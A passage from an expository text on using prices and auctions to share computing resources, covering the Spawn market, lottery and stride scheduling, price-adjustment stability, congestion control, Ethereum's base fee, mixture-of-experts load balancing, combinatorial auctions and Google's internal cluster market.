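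With many bidders, the highest and second-highest bids are nearly equal. Every waiting bid rises by its own rate in each slice, and the programs eventually spend all the money they bid, so the average price must equal the sum of the rates. If thirty programs' bids rise by 1 per slice and ten programs' bids rise by 3, the price settles near 60. Each program with a rate of 1 gets about 1/60 of the processor and each with a rate of 3 gets about 3/60, so a program's share is proportional to its rate. This calculation later became the argument for dropping the auction.

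### Spawn

Four years after the escalator paper, Waldspurger and colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) reported results from running Spawn, a market that auctioned idle time on ordinary Unix workstations from Sun and DEC.

Each idle machine ran its own auction for its next block of time. Each bid gave a length of time, a sum of money and a short description of the task. Shortly before the current block ended, the machine sold the next one in a second-price auction, in which a sole bidder paid nothing. The winner had the machine to itself for the block. The seller set a minimum length, so that programs would run long enough to justify the overhead of starting them, and a maximum, so that a returning owner would not wait long for the machine.

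Spawn avoided the sleeping-bidder problem by having a separate process, the resource manager, bid on a program's behalf. The resource manager also tracked prices on a few neighbouring machines, so the application needed no code for finding machines or negotiating for them. Tasks received money at a steady rate, and a task that kept losing saved it up, so its bids rose much as they would on an escalator.

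If a program used more time than it had bought, the resource manager killed it. Spawn could neither restart a killed program nor move a running one to another machine, so underestimating the running time could waste all the work done so far. To prevent this, Spawn gave the running program a right of first refusal on the next block of time at the going price.

### Sponsors and friendly bidders

Spawn was designed mainly to run large programs that split into many parts. A manager process starts subtasks and acts as their sponsor, deciding what fraction of its income each one receives. Subtasks can start and fund subtasks of their own in the same way. If the top manager receives 6 cents a second and divides it among three subtasks in the ratio 3:2:1, they receive 3, 2 and 1 cents a second. If the first subtask then splits all its income equally between two subtasks of its own, each gets 1.5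 cents a second.

A manager can save money for later but cannot create it. Under round robin, a program that started eight copies of itself got nine turns, but in Spawn the copies would have to share one program's income. A large program's tree of subtasks grows when prices fall, because the poorer subtasks at its edges can then afford machines, and shrinks when prices rise and they drop out. Whoever funds the root sets how much the whole tree can spend without having to direct any part of it.

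The subtasks of one program could still bid against each other and drive up their own price. Spawn therefore let a program name other tasks as "friendly", and the auction ignored friendly bids when it set the price. If the three highest bids for a block are 9, 7 and 4, and the first two come from friendly tasks in the same program, the task that bid 9 wins and pays 4 instead of 7.

Administrators supplied the top-level funding and negotiated each user's income. Some users could also earn money by selling time on their own machines.

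### How well Spawn worked

The group tested Spawn on Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average by running many random trials. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so these simulations can use as much processor time as they get. Their parts hardly need to communicate, so they are among the easiest programs to spread over a network.

In the first test, one simulation spread over one to nine otherwise idle workstations. The group compared its speed with that of independent copies without Spawn code. With 60-second blocks, Spawn achieved 89.7% of the ideal speed, an overhead of 10.3%. The overhead fell to 7.6% with 120-second blocks because programs started less often. The group attributed most of the loss to detailed logging and to a single file server that supplied programs to every machine, rather than to the auctions. A program whose parts exchange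 a lot of data would probably have done worse.

The group next tested whether simulations received processor time in proportion to their money. Several simulations competed, each with a different income, and each subtask bid all its money at the auction with the earliest free block. In runs of 20 to 30 minutes on 6 and 12 real machines, the shares of processor time stayed reasonably close to the shares of money. The group also simulated larger networks. In the table, the first two rows are simulations of whole networks, the third is a test on real machines, and the last is a calculation for one machine that repeatedly holds the same auction.

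| Test | Shares of money | Shares of time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 simulated machines, three tasks | 63%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |
| 64 simulated machines, three tasks | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |
| 6 workstations, one rich latecomer | 70% | about 60% |
| One repeated auction, three bidders | 50%, 33%, 17% | 53%, 31%, 16% |

In all three Spawn tests with three bidders, the richest got somewhat more than its share and the middle one somewhat less. In a test of urgency, a task with an income of 7 cents a second arrived while two others were running on 1 and 2 cents a second. It won its first auction 155 seconds later and then quickly took over most of the machines. A scheduler with fixed priorities could have run it at once. Spawn sold whole blocks of processor time and did not interrupt them, so a large budget bought a large share of the time but not an immediate start.

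Prices were predictable. With 6 cents a second entering a network of six machines, each machine should have earned 1 cent a second. The average was 0.98 cents, with a standard deviation of about 13%. On twelve machines, the same income should have given 0.5 cents, and the average was 0.487. When a third task doubled the money entering the six-machine network, the price doubled from 0.33 to 0.67 cents within a few rounds of auctions. Faster machines also cost more. One Sun model was worth 1.4 times as much to the programs as another because of its speed, and its price was about 1.7 times as high.

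These results show that Spawn's money divided processor time roughly as intended. They are much weaker evidence that the market gave time to the most valuable work. Every program wanted all the time it could get, so the price was the money coming in divided by the number of machines. If the administrators had doubled everyone's income, the price would have doubled and the shares would have stayed the same. The subtasks also bid everything they had, regardless of what a block was worth to them, so the argument that second-price auctions reward honest bidding did not apply.

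### Where Spawn struggled

Prices and earnings were harder to balance in larger networks. In most of the bigger tests, each machine dealt with only four neighbours, and a rich manager and its well-funded subtasks tended to start close together. Prices rose in that part of the network while machines further away stayed cheap. The group fixed this by having managers fund only the subtasks on the cheapest machines, which evened out prices. Even so, earnings took longer to balance as the network grew. In a simulation of 16 machines, the differences between machines' total earnings fell to about 13% of the average after 25 blocks. With 36 machines they were still 18% after 30 blocks, and with 64 machines 25% after 50. The group blamed the limited spread of price information and suggested contacting a few machines at random, or passing information up and down a hierarchy.

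Waldspurger and colleagues acknowledged other faults. Spawn was fragile and awkward to use. Starting a program involved too much overhead for small tasks, and if a machine failed or a task ran out of money, the application had to recover by itself. Spawn had some safeguards, but the group did not try to stop malicious users from forging money or cheating other programs. Miller and Drexler had designed protection before prices, whereas the Spawn experiments tested prices without protection, on simulations where there was no reason to cheat.

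The auction was unstable even in the simplest case. The group worked through an example in which one machine repeatedly auctions its time to three bidders, whose incomes are 1, 2 and 3 dollars a round. Suppose they have saved 2, 8 and 7 dollars. The second bidder wins, pays 7 and has 1 left. After the next round of income the three hold 3, 3 and 10, so the third bidder wins and pays 3. The price has dropped from 7 to 3 although no bidder's needs or income have changed. Over a long run the price averaged 6 dollars, the sum of the three incomes, but it kept swinging between 3 and 8. The rule for breaking ties also affected the size of the swings. Markets with more complicated bidders can oscillate for other reasons, which researchers try to explain with the theory of computational markets.

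### Bids without prices, and prices in simulation

Two earlier systems, Enterprise and Contract Net, assigned tasks through bidding without money. Miller and Drexler had used Enterprise to show what a scheduler loses without prices, and R. G. Smith published the Contract Net protocol in 1980. In both, a program with a task to hand out (the client) announces it, idle machines (the contractors) reply with bids, and the client awards the task to the best bidder. An Enterprise announcement includes a description of the task, an estimate of its running time and a priority. The client usually picks the machine with the earliest estimated finish time. Contractors can also choose among clients.

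This method finds a free machine with little overhead. In Malone's simulations, sharing tasks over the network was significantly better than running each one on its owner's machine, over a wide range of conditions. But Waldspurger and colleagues point out that because machines in Enterprise had no prices, a client could not choose a slow, cheap machine over a fast, expensive one. They add that with prices, Enterprise would not have needed priorities.

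Ferguson, Yemini and Nikolaou (1988) used prices in a simulated network of nine processors. Each job entered with a sum of money, and each processor sold its time and its network links to the highest bidder, solely to maximize its own revenue. Jobs weighed price against speed. For example, a job facing a price of 8 for a slice of time on its current machine could instead pay 3 on the next machine and 2 for the link, saving 3 if it could tolerate the delay. The simulated network performed as well as conventional methods for spreading load, and in many cases better. Changing how much money each job started with made little difference to overall performance, but Ferguson and his colleagues set these sums arbitrarily and did not examine what happened to individual jobs. Spawn's experiments were partly meant to do so, because the starting sums decide which jobs get served when machines are scarce.

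### Shares without an auction

If a repeated auction ends up dividing time in proportion to income, a scheduler can divide it that way directly, without bidding. Waldspurger and colleagues proposed this at the end of their paper on Spawn. It gives a stable price proportional to demand and avoids the messages that auctions need. In Spawn, every bidder had to contact the seller and wait for an answer. That overhead hardly matters for a one-minute block but would be too large for tasks lasting a few milliseconds.

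*Lottery Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1994) replaced income with tickets, which set each program's odds in a random draw for the next slice of processor time. A program with 3 of 6 tickets wins half the draws on average. Like the escalator, the lottery solves the sleeping-bidder problem, since a program only has to hold tickets. An unoptimised version for the Mach 3.0 operating system kernel had about the same overhead as Mach's usual scheduler.

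A lottery can divide processor time unevenly over short periods because the draws are random. A program with half the tickets should win 50 of 100 draws, but the result is typically off by about 5. Over 10,000 draws the typical error grows to about 50, though this is a smaller fraction of the total. *Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1995) removes the randomness. Each program has a stride, which is a large fixed number divided by its tickets, and a pass value that starts equal to the stride. The scheduler always runs the program with the lowest pass value, then adds the program's stride to it. Suppose A, B and C hold 3, 2 and 1 tickets, and the fixed number is 6. Their strides are 2, 3 and 6. The table gives the pass values at the start of each slice, with ties going to the earlier letter.

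| Slice | A | B | C | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | A |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | C |

After six slices the pass values are 8, 9 and 12, each 6 higher than at the start, so the pattern repeats. A has run three times, B twice and C once, whereas the repeated auction with the same ratio of incomes divided the time 3.43:2:1. Under stride scheduling, the split between any two programs is never more than one slice away from what their tickets imply, however long they run. One program's total can drift further from its ideal if a few programs hold most of the tickets and many others hold very few. Waldspurger and Weihl reduced this error with a version that groups programs into a hierarchy. If a program uses only part of its slice, its pass value rises by only that part of its stride, so it does not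 lose time it was entitled to.

Tickets kept several features of Spawn's sponsors. A program that requests a service from another program can lend it tickets until the reply arrives, much as a client in the 1988 design passes along an expense account. *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger, 1995) also describes currencies, which let a group of programs divide a share among themselves. If two teams each hold half of a machine and one prints ten times as many tickets in its own currency, it only changes how its own half is divided.

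Programs do not spend tickets as they would money. A program in Spawn that stayed out of the market during a busy hour still had its money afterwards. Under stride scheduling, a program that leaves and comes back normally gets credit only for the part of a stride it had already waited before it left. It gains nothing by staying away at busy times, so it has no reason to move less urgent work to quiet ones. Someone also still has to decide how to divide the tickets, a difficulty Lai illustrated with Alice and Bob.

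Operating systems adopted the shares without the market. *A Proportional Share Resource Allocation Algorithm* proposes shares for work with deadlines, such as video, so that a user could slow down a videoconference to let a search through a large mail database finish sooner. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, adopted a default scheduler in 2007 that divides processor time in proportion to weights, and the scheduler that replaced it in 2023 kept the weights. Users and administrators set the weights through priority levels, and administrators can also give a weight to a group of programs. Programs don't pay for their weights or earn anything by giving them up.

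## How prices are found and when they fail to settle

An auction for one slice of processor time needs only the two highest bids. But many programs share network capacity, memory and the hours of a large cluster at once, and each can take more or less, so a single price per unit has to make their total purchases equal the available supply. The planner's problem determines this price, and a simple program can find it using only the amounts buyers ask for.

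### From the planner's problem to a price

Suppose three users share a network link with a capacity of 10. A user who gets *x* units receives a value of *w* log *x*, where log is the natural logarithm and the weights *w* are 1, 2 and 2. Each extra unit therefore adds less value than the one before. A planner who knows all this wants to maximise

log *x*₁ + 2 log *x*₂ + 2 log *x*₃, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 10.

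The solution takes four steps:

1. The planner replaces the capacity limit with a charge of *p* for every unit above 10 and a credit of *p* for every unit below it. The quantity to maximise becomes the total value minus *p*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 10). Mathematicians call *p* the multiplier on the limit.

2. Regrouping the terms gives (log *x*₁ − *px*₁) + (2 log *x*₂ − *px*₂) + (2 log *x*₃ − *px*₃) + 10*p*. Each bracket contains only one user's share, and it equals that user's value minus a payment of *p* per unit. Each user can therefore maximise their own bracket without knowing anything about the others.

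3. A little more capacity adds value at a rate of *w*/*x* and costs *p*. The user buys until the two are equal, so *x* = *w*/*p*.

4. Together the three users ask for 5/*p*. This equals 10 when *p* = 0.5, and the shares are then 2, 4 and 4.

The multiplier is also the shadow price, the gain in total value from one more unit of capacity. If the capacity were 10.1 instead of 10, every share would grow by 1% and the total value would rise by 5 × log 1.01, or about 0.05. That is about 0.5 per unit of added capacity.

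No other division gives a higher total value. At a price of 0.5, no user can gain by buying a different amount, so total value minus total payments is no higher in any other division. Payments can't be higher either, because the users already pay for all 10 units. Total value therefore can't be higher. This proof does not depend on logarithms, and it holds for any goods as long as a market-clearing price exists. Diminishing value guarantees that one exists here.

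Low and Lapsley (1999) applied this method to computer networks in *Optimization Flow Control—I*. They point out that a central solution would require knowing every sender's value function and, because senders share links, coordinating potentially all of them. With prices, a sender needs only one number, the total price of the links it uses.

### Finding the price by trial

The link's owner doesn't know the weights, so can't calculate 0.5 directly. The owner could ask each user for a full demand curve, as the auctioneer did in Ygge and Akkermans's building. But Lazar and Semret (1998) noted in *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* that a full description of such a curve can in theory be infinitely long. In their auction a bid is just two numbers, a quantity and a price per unit, and bidders revise it as they see the other bids. The auction serves the highest prices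 first, and each winner pays what the bidders it displaced had offered for the units they lost. Suppose A bids for 4 units at 5, B for 5 units at 3 and C for 6 units at 1, with 10 units for sale. A gets 4, B gets 5 and C gets the last unit. Without A, C would have had 4 more units, so A pays 4 × 1 = 4. Lazar and Semret proved that, if each bidder's value for extra units keeps diminishing, bidding the true value of the last unit is never much worse than the best possible bid.

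An even simpler method asks users only how much they want at the current price. It raises the price when they want too much and lowers it when they want too little:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) + *a* *z*(*t*)

Here *z* is the excess demand and *a* is the step size. In the example, *z* = 5/*p* − 10. With *a* = 0.05 and a starting price of 1, the price settles within a few rounds.

| Round | Price | Amount requested | Excess demand |
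|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 6.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 8.57 | −1.43 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 9.77 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 9.99 | −0.01 |

With *a* = 0.2, the first step lowers the price from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0. At a price of zero, every user wants an unlimited amount, so the rule cannot compute the next price.

How strongly demand reacts to price limits the step size *a*. Near the solution, raising the price by a small amount *e* lowers demand by 20*e*, because the slope of 5/*p* at 0.5 is −5/0.25 = −20. The next round's error is therefore (1 − 20*a*)*e*. Errors shrink only if 1 − 20*a* lies between −1 and 1, so *a* must be below 0.1. At 0.05 the factor is zero, which explains why the price settles so quickly in the table. At 0.08 it is −0.6, so the price overshoots every round, but by less each time.

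Above the limit, the price can cycle instead of diverging. With *a* = 0.12, it ends up alternating forever between about 0.845 and 0.355, while demand alternates between 5.9 and 14.1. Average demand is exactly 10, so the market would appear to work if only averages were reported. With *a* = 0.15, a price of 0.83 falls to 0.23, rises to 1.94 and returns to 0.83.

The largest safe step also depends on the size of the market. With ten times as many users and ten times the capacity, the right price is still 0.5, but demand reacts ten times as strongly, so the largest safe step falls to 0.01. An operator who has tuned the step on a small system has to reduce it when the system grows.

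### Congestion control as pricing

Computers on the internet have long shared links through similar rules. Under TCP, the protocol that has carried most internet traffic, each sender sets its own rate rather than having routers assign one. It gradually speeds up until a packet goes missing, which it takes as a sign of congestion, and then cuts its rate sharply, typically by half. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

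In *Rate control in communication networks* (1998), Kelly, Maulloo and Tan analysed generalisations of these rules and showed that they solve a planner's problem like the one above. In their model, the congestion signals from all the links on a route add up to a price *p* per unit of traffic. A sender with weight *w* and rate *x* changes its rate in proportion to *w* − *px*, so it stops adjusting when *x* = *w*/*p*, as the three users did. Kelly and his colleagues proved stability by finding a quantity, related to the network's total value, that every adjustment moves in the same direction until it reaches its best level.

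They call the resulting allocation proportionally fair. This means that in a move to any other feasible allocation, the percentage changes in the senders' rates, each multiplied by the sender's weight, add up to zero or less.

Proportional fairness can give senders with equal weights different rates. Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 10, lie end to end. One sender uses both, and each link also carries a sender of its own, all with weight 1. The price settles at 0.15 per unit on each link. The long-distance sender pays 0.30 per unit and gets a rate of 3.33, while the two local senders pay 0.15 per unit and get 6.67 each. The long-distance sender gets half as much because each unit it sends takes capacity from both local senders.

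In Low and Lapsley's version, each link calculates its own price by comparing the total traffic it carries with its capacity and applying the rule above, using only local information. They proved that senders' rates converge to the best allocation if the step is small enough. The step must be smaller when routes are longer, when more senders share the busiest link and when senders react more strongly to price. The rates still converge when information is outdated, as long as there is some upper limit on the time between updates. The proof covers only a fixed set of senders and links, and the basic scheme required links to send their prices to senders, which the internet had no way of doing. In later work they reduced the feedback to a single mark on a packet.

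Nobody pays these prices. A sender slows down because its software is programmed to, and a sender that ignored the signals would take capacity from those that follow them. The arrangement most resembles a planner using shadow prices, except that thousands of machines share the calculation.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum users pay for computation, which is measured in units called gas, and each block of transactions can hold only a limited amount of gas. Until 2021, the operators who assembled blocks (then called miners) sold this space in a first-price auction, so users had to guess what others would bid. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) complained in *EIP-1559* that this required complex fee-estimation software, and that users often overpaid even with it.

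Their proposal, which Ethereum adopted in 2021, sets a base fee per unit of gas by formula:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) / target)

The target is half the maximum size of a block. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. Six full blocks in a row roughly double it. A user states a maximum price and a tip for the operator. If the base fee is 10, the maximum is 15 and the tip is 2, the user pays 12. If the base fee rises to 14, the user pays 15 and the tip shrinks to 1. If it rises to 16, the transaction has to wait.

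The system destroys the base fee instead of giving it to the operator, who might otherwise manipulate the fee to collect more. Operators could still lower the fee by producing empty blocks. Buterin and colleagues considered this unlikely, since any operator who abandoned the scheme would earn more than the others while it lasted.

The formula uses percentages where the earlier rule used absolute amounts, so the same setting works for a market of any size. If users spend a fixed sum regardless of price, like the three users on the link, each block closes exactly one eighth of the gap between the current fee and the right one. Starting from 1, the fee would reach 0.535 after 20 blocks, which is much slower than in the earlier table. It would become unstable only if a 1% rise in the fee cut demand by more than 16%.

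Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ* explains that blocks can grow to twice the target, which absorbs some sudden changes in demand that would otherwise change the fee. The formula also has a small flaw, because a full block followed by an empty one uses the target amount on average but leaves the fee at 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984 of its starting value. Feist's *Exponential EIP-1559 explainer* (2022) describes an exponential version, suggested for a separate kind of data on Ethereum. In this version the fee depends on the running total of use above the target, so the order of full and empty blocks makes no difference.

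Docs.rs' *alloy-eips 2.0.5*, the documentation of a current software library for Ethereum, still gives the divisor of 8 and the maximum of twice the target. It also gives a minimum fee of 7 wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's currency, because an eighth of 7 is less than 1 and the calculation rounds down. The amount of gas on sale, however, does not respond to the price. Under Buterin and colleagues' rules, operators decide whether to change the block limit, which can change by less than 1/1024 from one block to the next.

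### Balancing experts inside a neural network

Some of the largest AI models also use prices of this kind to route data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel subnetworks called experts. A component called the router scores how well each expert suits each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have many parameters while using only a fraction of them for each token.

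Without correction, the router tends to overuse a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve, and receive even more tokens, while the machines holding the others sit idle. A common remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), a stronger penalty evens out the load but can hurt the main task, because it works against specialisation.

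Another remedy is to put a price on each expert's capacity. If every expert should handle the same number of tokens, finding the best assignment is a planner's problem of maximising the total score within each expert's quota. In 2021 Mike Lewis and colleagues did this with an auction algorithm in a design called BASE layers. In auction algorithms of this type, each token bids for the expert with the highest score after subtracting its price, and prices rise until the quotas hold. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) points out that the auction takes many rounds, and training would have to repeat it for every such layer and every batch of data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason why routers in production generally use rules that need less computation.

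*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), by Lean Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a rule that needs less computation. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to its scores when it chooses experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of every underloaded one by the same amount. Han and Zhong showed that this is a price adjustment in which a lower bias is a higher price. The training program makes only one adjustment per batch, instead of searching for the right price before the batch can continue. DeepSeek used the method for its V3 and V4 models.

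Suppose four tokens are each assigned to one of two experts. The first expert scores higher for all four tokens, by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so without biases it gets all of them. Each batch widens the gap between the two biases by 0.002. The token with the smallest margin switches to the second expert after about 100 batches, and the next after about 200. The loads are then equal and the biases stop changing.

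Han and Zhong proved that if the scores never change and the step is small enough, every expert's load ends up within *E* − 1 tokens of its target, where *E* is the number of experts. In their experiments, 64 experts shared about 262,000 tokens a batch and each token went to six experts, so the target was 24,576 tokens per expert and the guaranteed error was at most 63. But the proof requires a step smaller than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' preferences, which is tiny with so many tokens, and scores change during training. For changing scores they proved a weaker result, which requires steps that shrink over time.

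They also trained small, billion-parameter models under several rules and, for each rule, kept the settings with the lowest error on unseen text (the validation loss).

| Balancing method | Validation loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training objective | 3.690 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek's fixed step | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking with the number of batches | 3.682 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking with its square root | 3.646 | 0.090 |

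The models with the penalty balanced the load best but were the worst at predicting text. The differences are small, and the models were far smaller than those companies deploy.

More recent methods calculate the price directly. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) derives it from the assignment problem. Quantile balancing, which Jianlin Su proposed in February 2026, calculates how large a bias an expert would need to win each token, then sets the bias at the level that wins the right fraction of them. For the four tokens above, it sets the gap to 0.6 in a single update. At that gap, the experts tie for the second token, and the first expert can keep two tokens. The method works like an auctioneer who sees the whole demand curve, and it has no step size to tune.

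The calculation needs data from every machine that took part in the batch. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some implementations average each machine's own estimate, while the developers of the Kimi K3 model combine approximate counts from all of them. Neitemeier and colleagues compute the exact figure with two rounds of counting. In a model with 256 experts, this left the busiest expert in the worst layer with 74% more than the average load, compared with 92% more when the machines' estimates were averaged. Within the small groups of tokens that machines process together, the busiest expert still had more than six times its average share. A single price per expert can't balance the load in every group. These figures come from one training run of each version.

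Similar prices can direct whole requests between models. *RouterWise* (2026) sends each prompt to the model whose score is highest after its price is subtracted, so the program can route each prompt separately. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) calculates shadow prices for a fixed set of running copies of a model and splits a class of requests only between copies that tie for best once those prices are included.

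These systems have prices but no owners or budgets. An expert earns nothing when its price rises, and there is no incentive to exaggerate a token's score. The systems are good evidence that adjusting a price is an effective way to share capacity with little overhead, but they provide little evidence about whether programs with their own money would behave as well.

### Delay and crowds of similar buyers

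The adjustment rule assumed that the price responds to current demand. If the price responds to demand from an earlier round, it keeps rising after buyers have cut back. For the link with three users, this delay considerably lowers the largest safe step.

| Rounds of delay | Largest safe step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.0075 |

With a step of 0.05, the price settled in five rounds without delay, but one round of delay puts that step exactly at the limit of stability. A smaller step restores stability, but the price then takes longer to adjust when demand really changes.

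Delay is more harmful when buyers are alike. Suppose 100 programs compete for 50 units, each wants one, and a unit is worth 0.6 to all of them. Demand is 100 just below 0.6 and zero just above it, so the price keeps jumping back and forth across 0.6 however small the step. If the values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, demand falls smoothly as the price rises, and any step below 0.008 brings the price to 0.6, where exactly 50 programs buy.

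Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied this problem in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988). In their model, many programs choose between resources whose usefulness depends on how many others are using them. Each program reconsiders its choice from time to time and moves to whichever resource looks better, based on information that may be late or inaccurate. If *f* is the fraction of programs using the first resource, it changes at the rate

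*α*(*ρ* − *f*)

where *α* is how often programs reconsider and *ρ* is the fraction that would now judge the first resource better. Without delay, the system settles. If *ρ* depends on what *f* was some time ago, programs keep moving to a resource that has already filled up. As the delay grows, the fraction overshoots and then settles, later oscillates without end, and in some cases becomes chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different histories. Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman simulated such systems in 1989 and found the oscillations and chaos that the theory predicted.

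Inaccurate information can help stabilise a system, because programs that misjudge in different ways don't all move at once. Hogg and Huberman (1991) gave programs different ways of deciding, and increased the number using whichever way had worked best. The resulting mix could also stabilise a system that was chaotic when all programs decided in the same way. A repeated auction can oscillate even without late information, as Spawn's prices did when no bidder's needs had changed.

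Although these results concern simple programs in simple models, they are a warning for a market of AI agents, because many agents running on copies of the same model might react to a price in the same way at the same time.

### When no price clears the market

Slower steps and varied buyers don't help if no market-clearing price exists, which can happen when a buyer needs several things together. A program often needs processor time and memory on the same machine, or twenty machines at once, so Google's clock auction for its clusters takes bids on bundles.

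The smallest example has two items and two buyers. Buyer A values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0. Buyer B values any one item at 2 and gains nothing from a second. Giving A both items produces a value of 3, and the best alternative, giving B one item, produces 2.

No pair of prices clears this market. By the proof given for the link, clearing prices would have to produce the allocation with the highest total value, so A would have to get both items. B buys nothing only if each item costs at least 2. The two items together then cost at least 4, but A won't pay more than 3 for them.

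The adjustment rule would never settle, because no prices balance supply and demand. While the pair costs less than 3, A wants both items and B wants one, so prices rise. Once the pair costs more than 3, A drops out and B wants only the cheaper item. The price of the unwanted item then falls until A returns, and the cycle repeats.

This problem does not arise for experts in a neural network, because a token's score for one expert does not depend on which other experts it gets. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that there is always a set of biases that supports the best balanced assignment. More generally, one price per item works when items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another. A's items are complements, so when one becomes too expensive, A stops wanting the other as well.

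The difficulty shrinks in relative terms as markets grow. Suppose there are two buyers like A, two like B, and four items. At a price of 1.5 each, one A buys a pair for 3 and breaks even, the other A buys nothing, and each B buys one item and gains 0.5. All four items sell, for the highest possible total value of 7. With three of each buyer and six items, there is again no price that clears the market. The best total is 10, compared with 10.5 if buyers could take fractions of bundles. That gap of 0.5 is the same as in the smallest market, where the best total was only 3.

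### The cost of finding the best allocation

In a combinatorial auction, the seller accepts bids on whole bundles instead of pricing single items, and chooses the combination of bids with the highest total. In the example, A bids 3 for the pair, B bids 2 for either item, and A wins.

Choosing the winning bids becomes hard when there are many items and the bundles overlap. Thirty items can form more than a billion bundles. Michael Rothkopf, Aleksandar Pekeč and Ronald Harstad showed in 1998 that this problem is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known method explodes in the worst cases. Most computer scientists doubt that a method that avoids this exists.

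Any network of points joined by lines can be turned into a combinatorial auction. Each line is an item, and each point is a bidder who will pay 1 for all the lines that touch it and nothing for fewer. Two points joined by a line can't both win, because both need that line. The best set of winners is therefore the largest set of points with no lines between them. Finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem, and a program that could quickly solve every combinatorial auction could quickly solve this problem too.

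Even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. If P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/√*m* of the best total for *m* items, or about a tenth for 100 items. This limits only what can be guaranteed, and practical software often solves large auctions exactly. Restricting the bundles also helps. If every bid is for a run of consecutive time slots on one machine, a program can find the best combination quickly by working through the slots in order.

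Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, showed that communication can be a bottleneck even with unlimited computing power. In their example, two bidders divide an even number of items. Each bidder values any bundle of more than half the items at 1, any bundle of less than half at 0, and each bundle of exactly half at either 0 or 1. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best division requires, in the worst case, at least as many bits of communication as there are half-size bundles. With 30 items, that is about 155 million bits, and the number nearly quadruples with every two items added.

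The proof pairs each possible bidder with an opposite, who values a given half of the items at 1 exactly when the first bidder values the other half at 0. Any split between a bidder and its opposite is worth at most 1. If two pairs produced the same messages, each bidder would still send the same messages after the pairs swapped partners, so the procedure would give the same answer. But at least one of the swapped pairs has a split worth 2, and no single answer is best for both. So every pair needs its own sequence of messages, and there are so many pairs that some sequences must be extremely long.

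Nisan and Segal also proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must reveal prices that support it. This partly supports Hayek, since even a planner who never mentions prices has to gather enough information to state them. But the prices may have to cover whole bundles and differ from buyer to buyer, in which case they are no longer the short summary that made the tin market work. The bound applies both to a market and to a central scheduler that has to ask programs what they need. A planner can avoid it only if it already has the values, as the router in a neural network does when it has calculated every score itself.

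## Markets for shared computer clusters

Finding the best combination of bids for bundles of resources can take too long. So when Google set up a market for its own clusters, its engineers settled for prices at which the winning bids would not exceed the supply.

### Google's internal auctions

Google's engineering teams share clusters of machines in many places, and each team has a quota of processor capacity, memory and disk space. Operators traditionally set these quotas by hand. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (about 2009), by Murray Stokely and colleagues at Google, argues that this works for small systems, but that in large ones the operator needs to know too much, and some clusters run short while others have plenty to spare. The experimental market it describes sold quota for long-term use, while ordinary schedulers still decided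 which job ran on which machine.

Each type of resource in each cluster had its own price. Teams received "budget dollars", an internal currency, and could trade with each other and with the company. To bid, a team listed one or more bundles of resources and the most it would pay for any one of them. For example, a team might offer 500 budget dollars for 100 processors and 400 gigabytes of memory in either of two clusters. A team that wanted to sell stated the least it would accept.

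Google started each resource at a reserve price, which was its cost multiplied by a weight that depended on how busy the cluster was. The weight was above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. It rose much more between 80% and 99% use than between 15% and 40%, because Google had no wish to move teams from one quiet cluster to another. The auction then ran as a simulation:

1. Every price starts at its reserve.

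2. For each team, a small program finds the cheapest of the team's bundles at current prices. It requests that bundle if the cost is within the team's limit, and otherwise requests nothing.

3. The auctioneer adds up the requests and subtracts what the company and the selling teams offer.

4. If no resource has excess demand, the auction ends and the winners pay the current prices.

5. Otherwise, the auctioneer raises the price of each resource in excess demand and returns to step 2. The increase is proportional to the excess demand, up to a cap.

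This is the adjustment rule from the network link, except that prices never fall and their increases are capped. Without the cap, prices tended to move too quickly in the early rounds and too slowly in the later ones.

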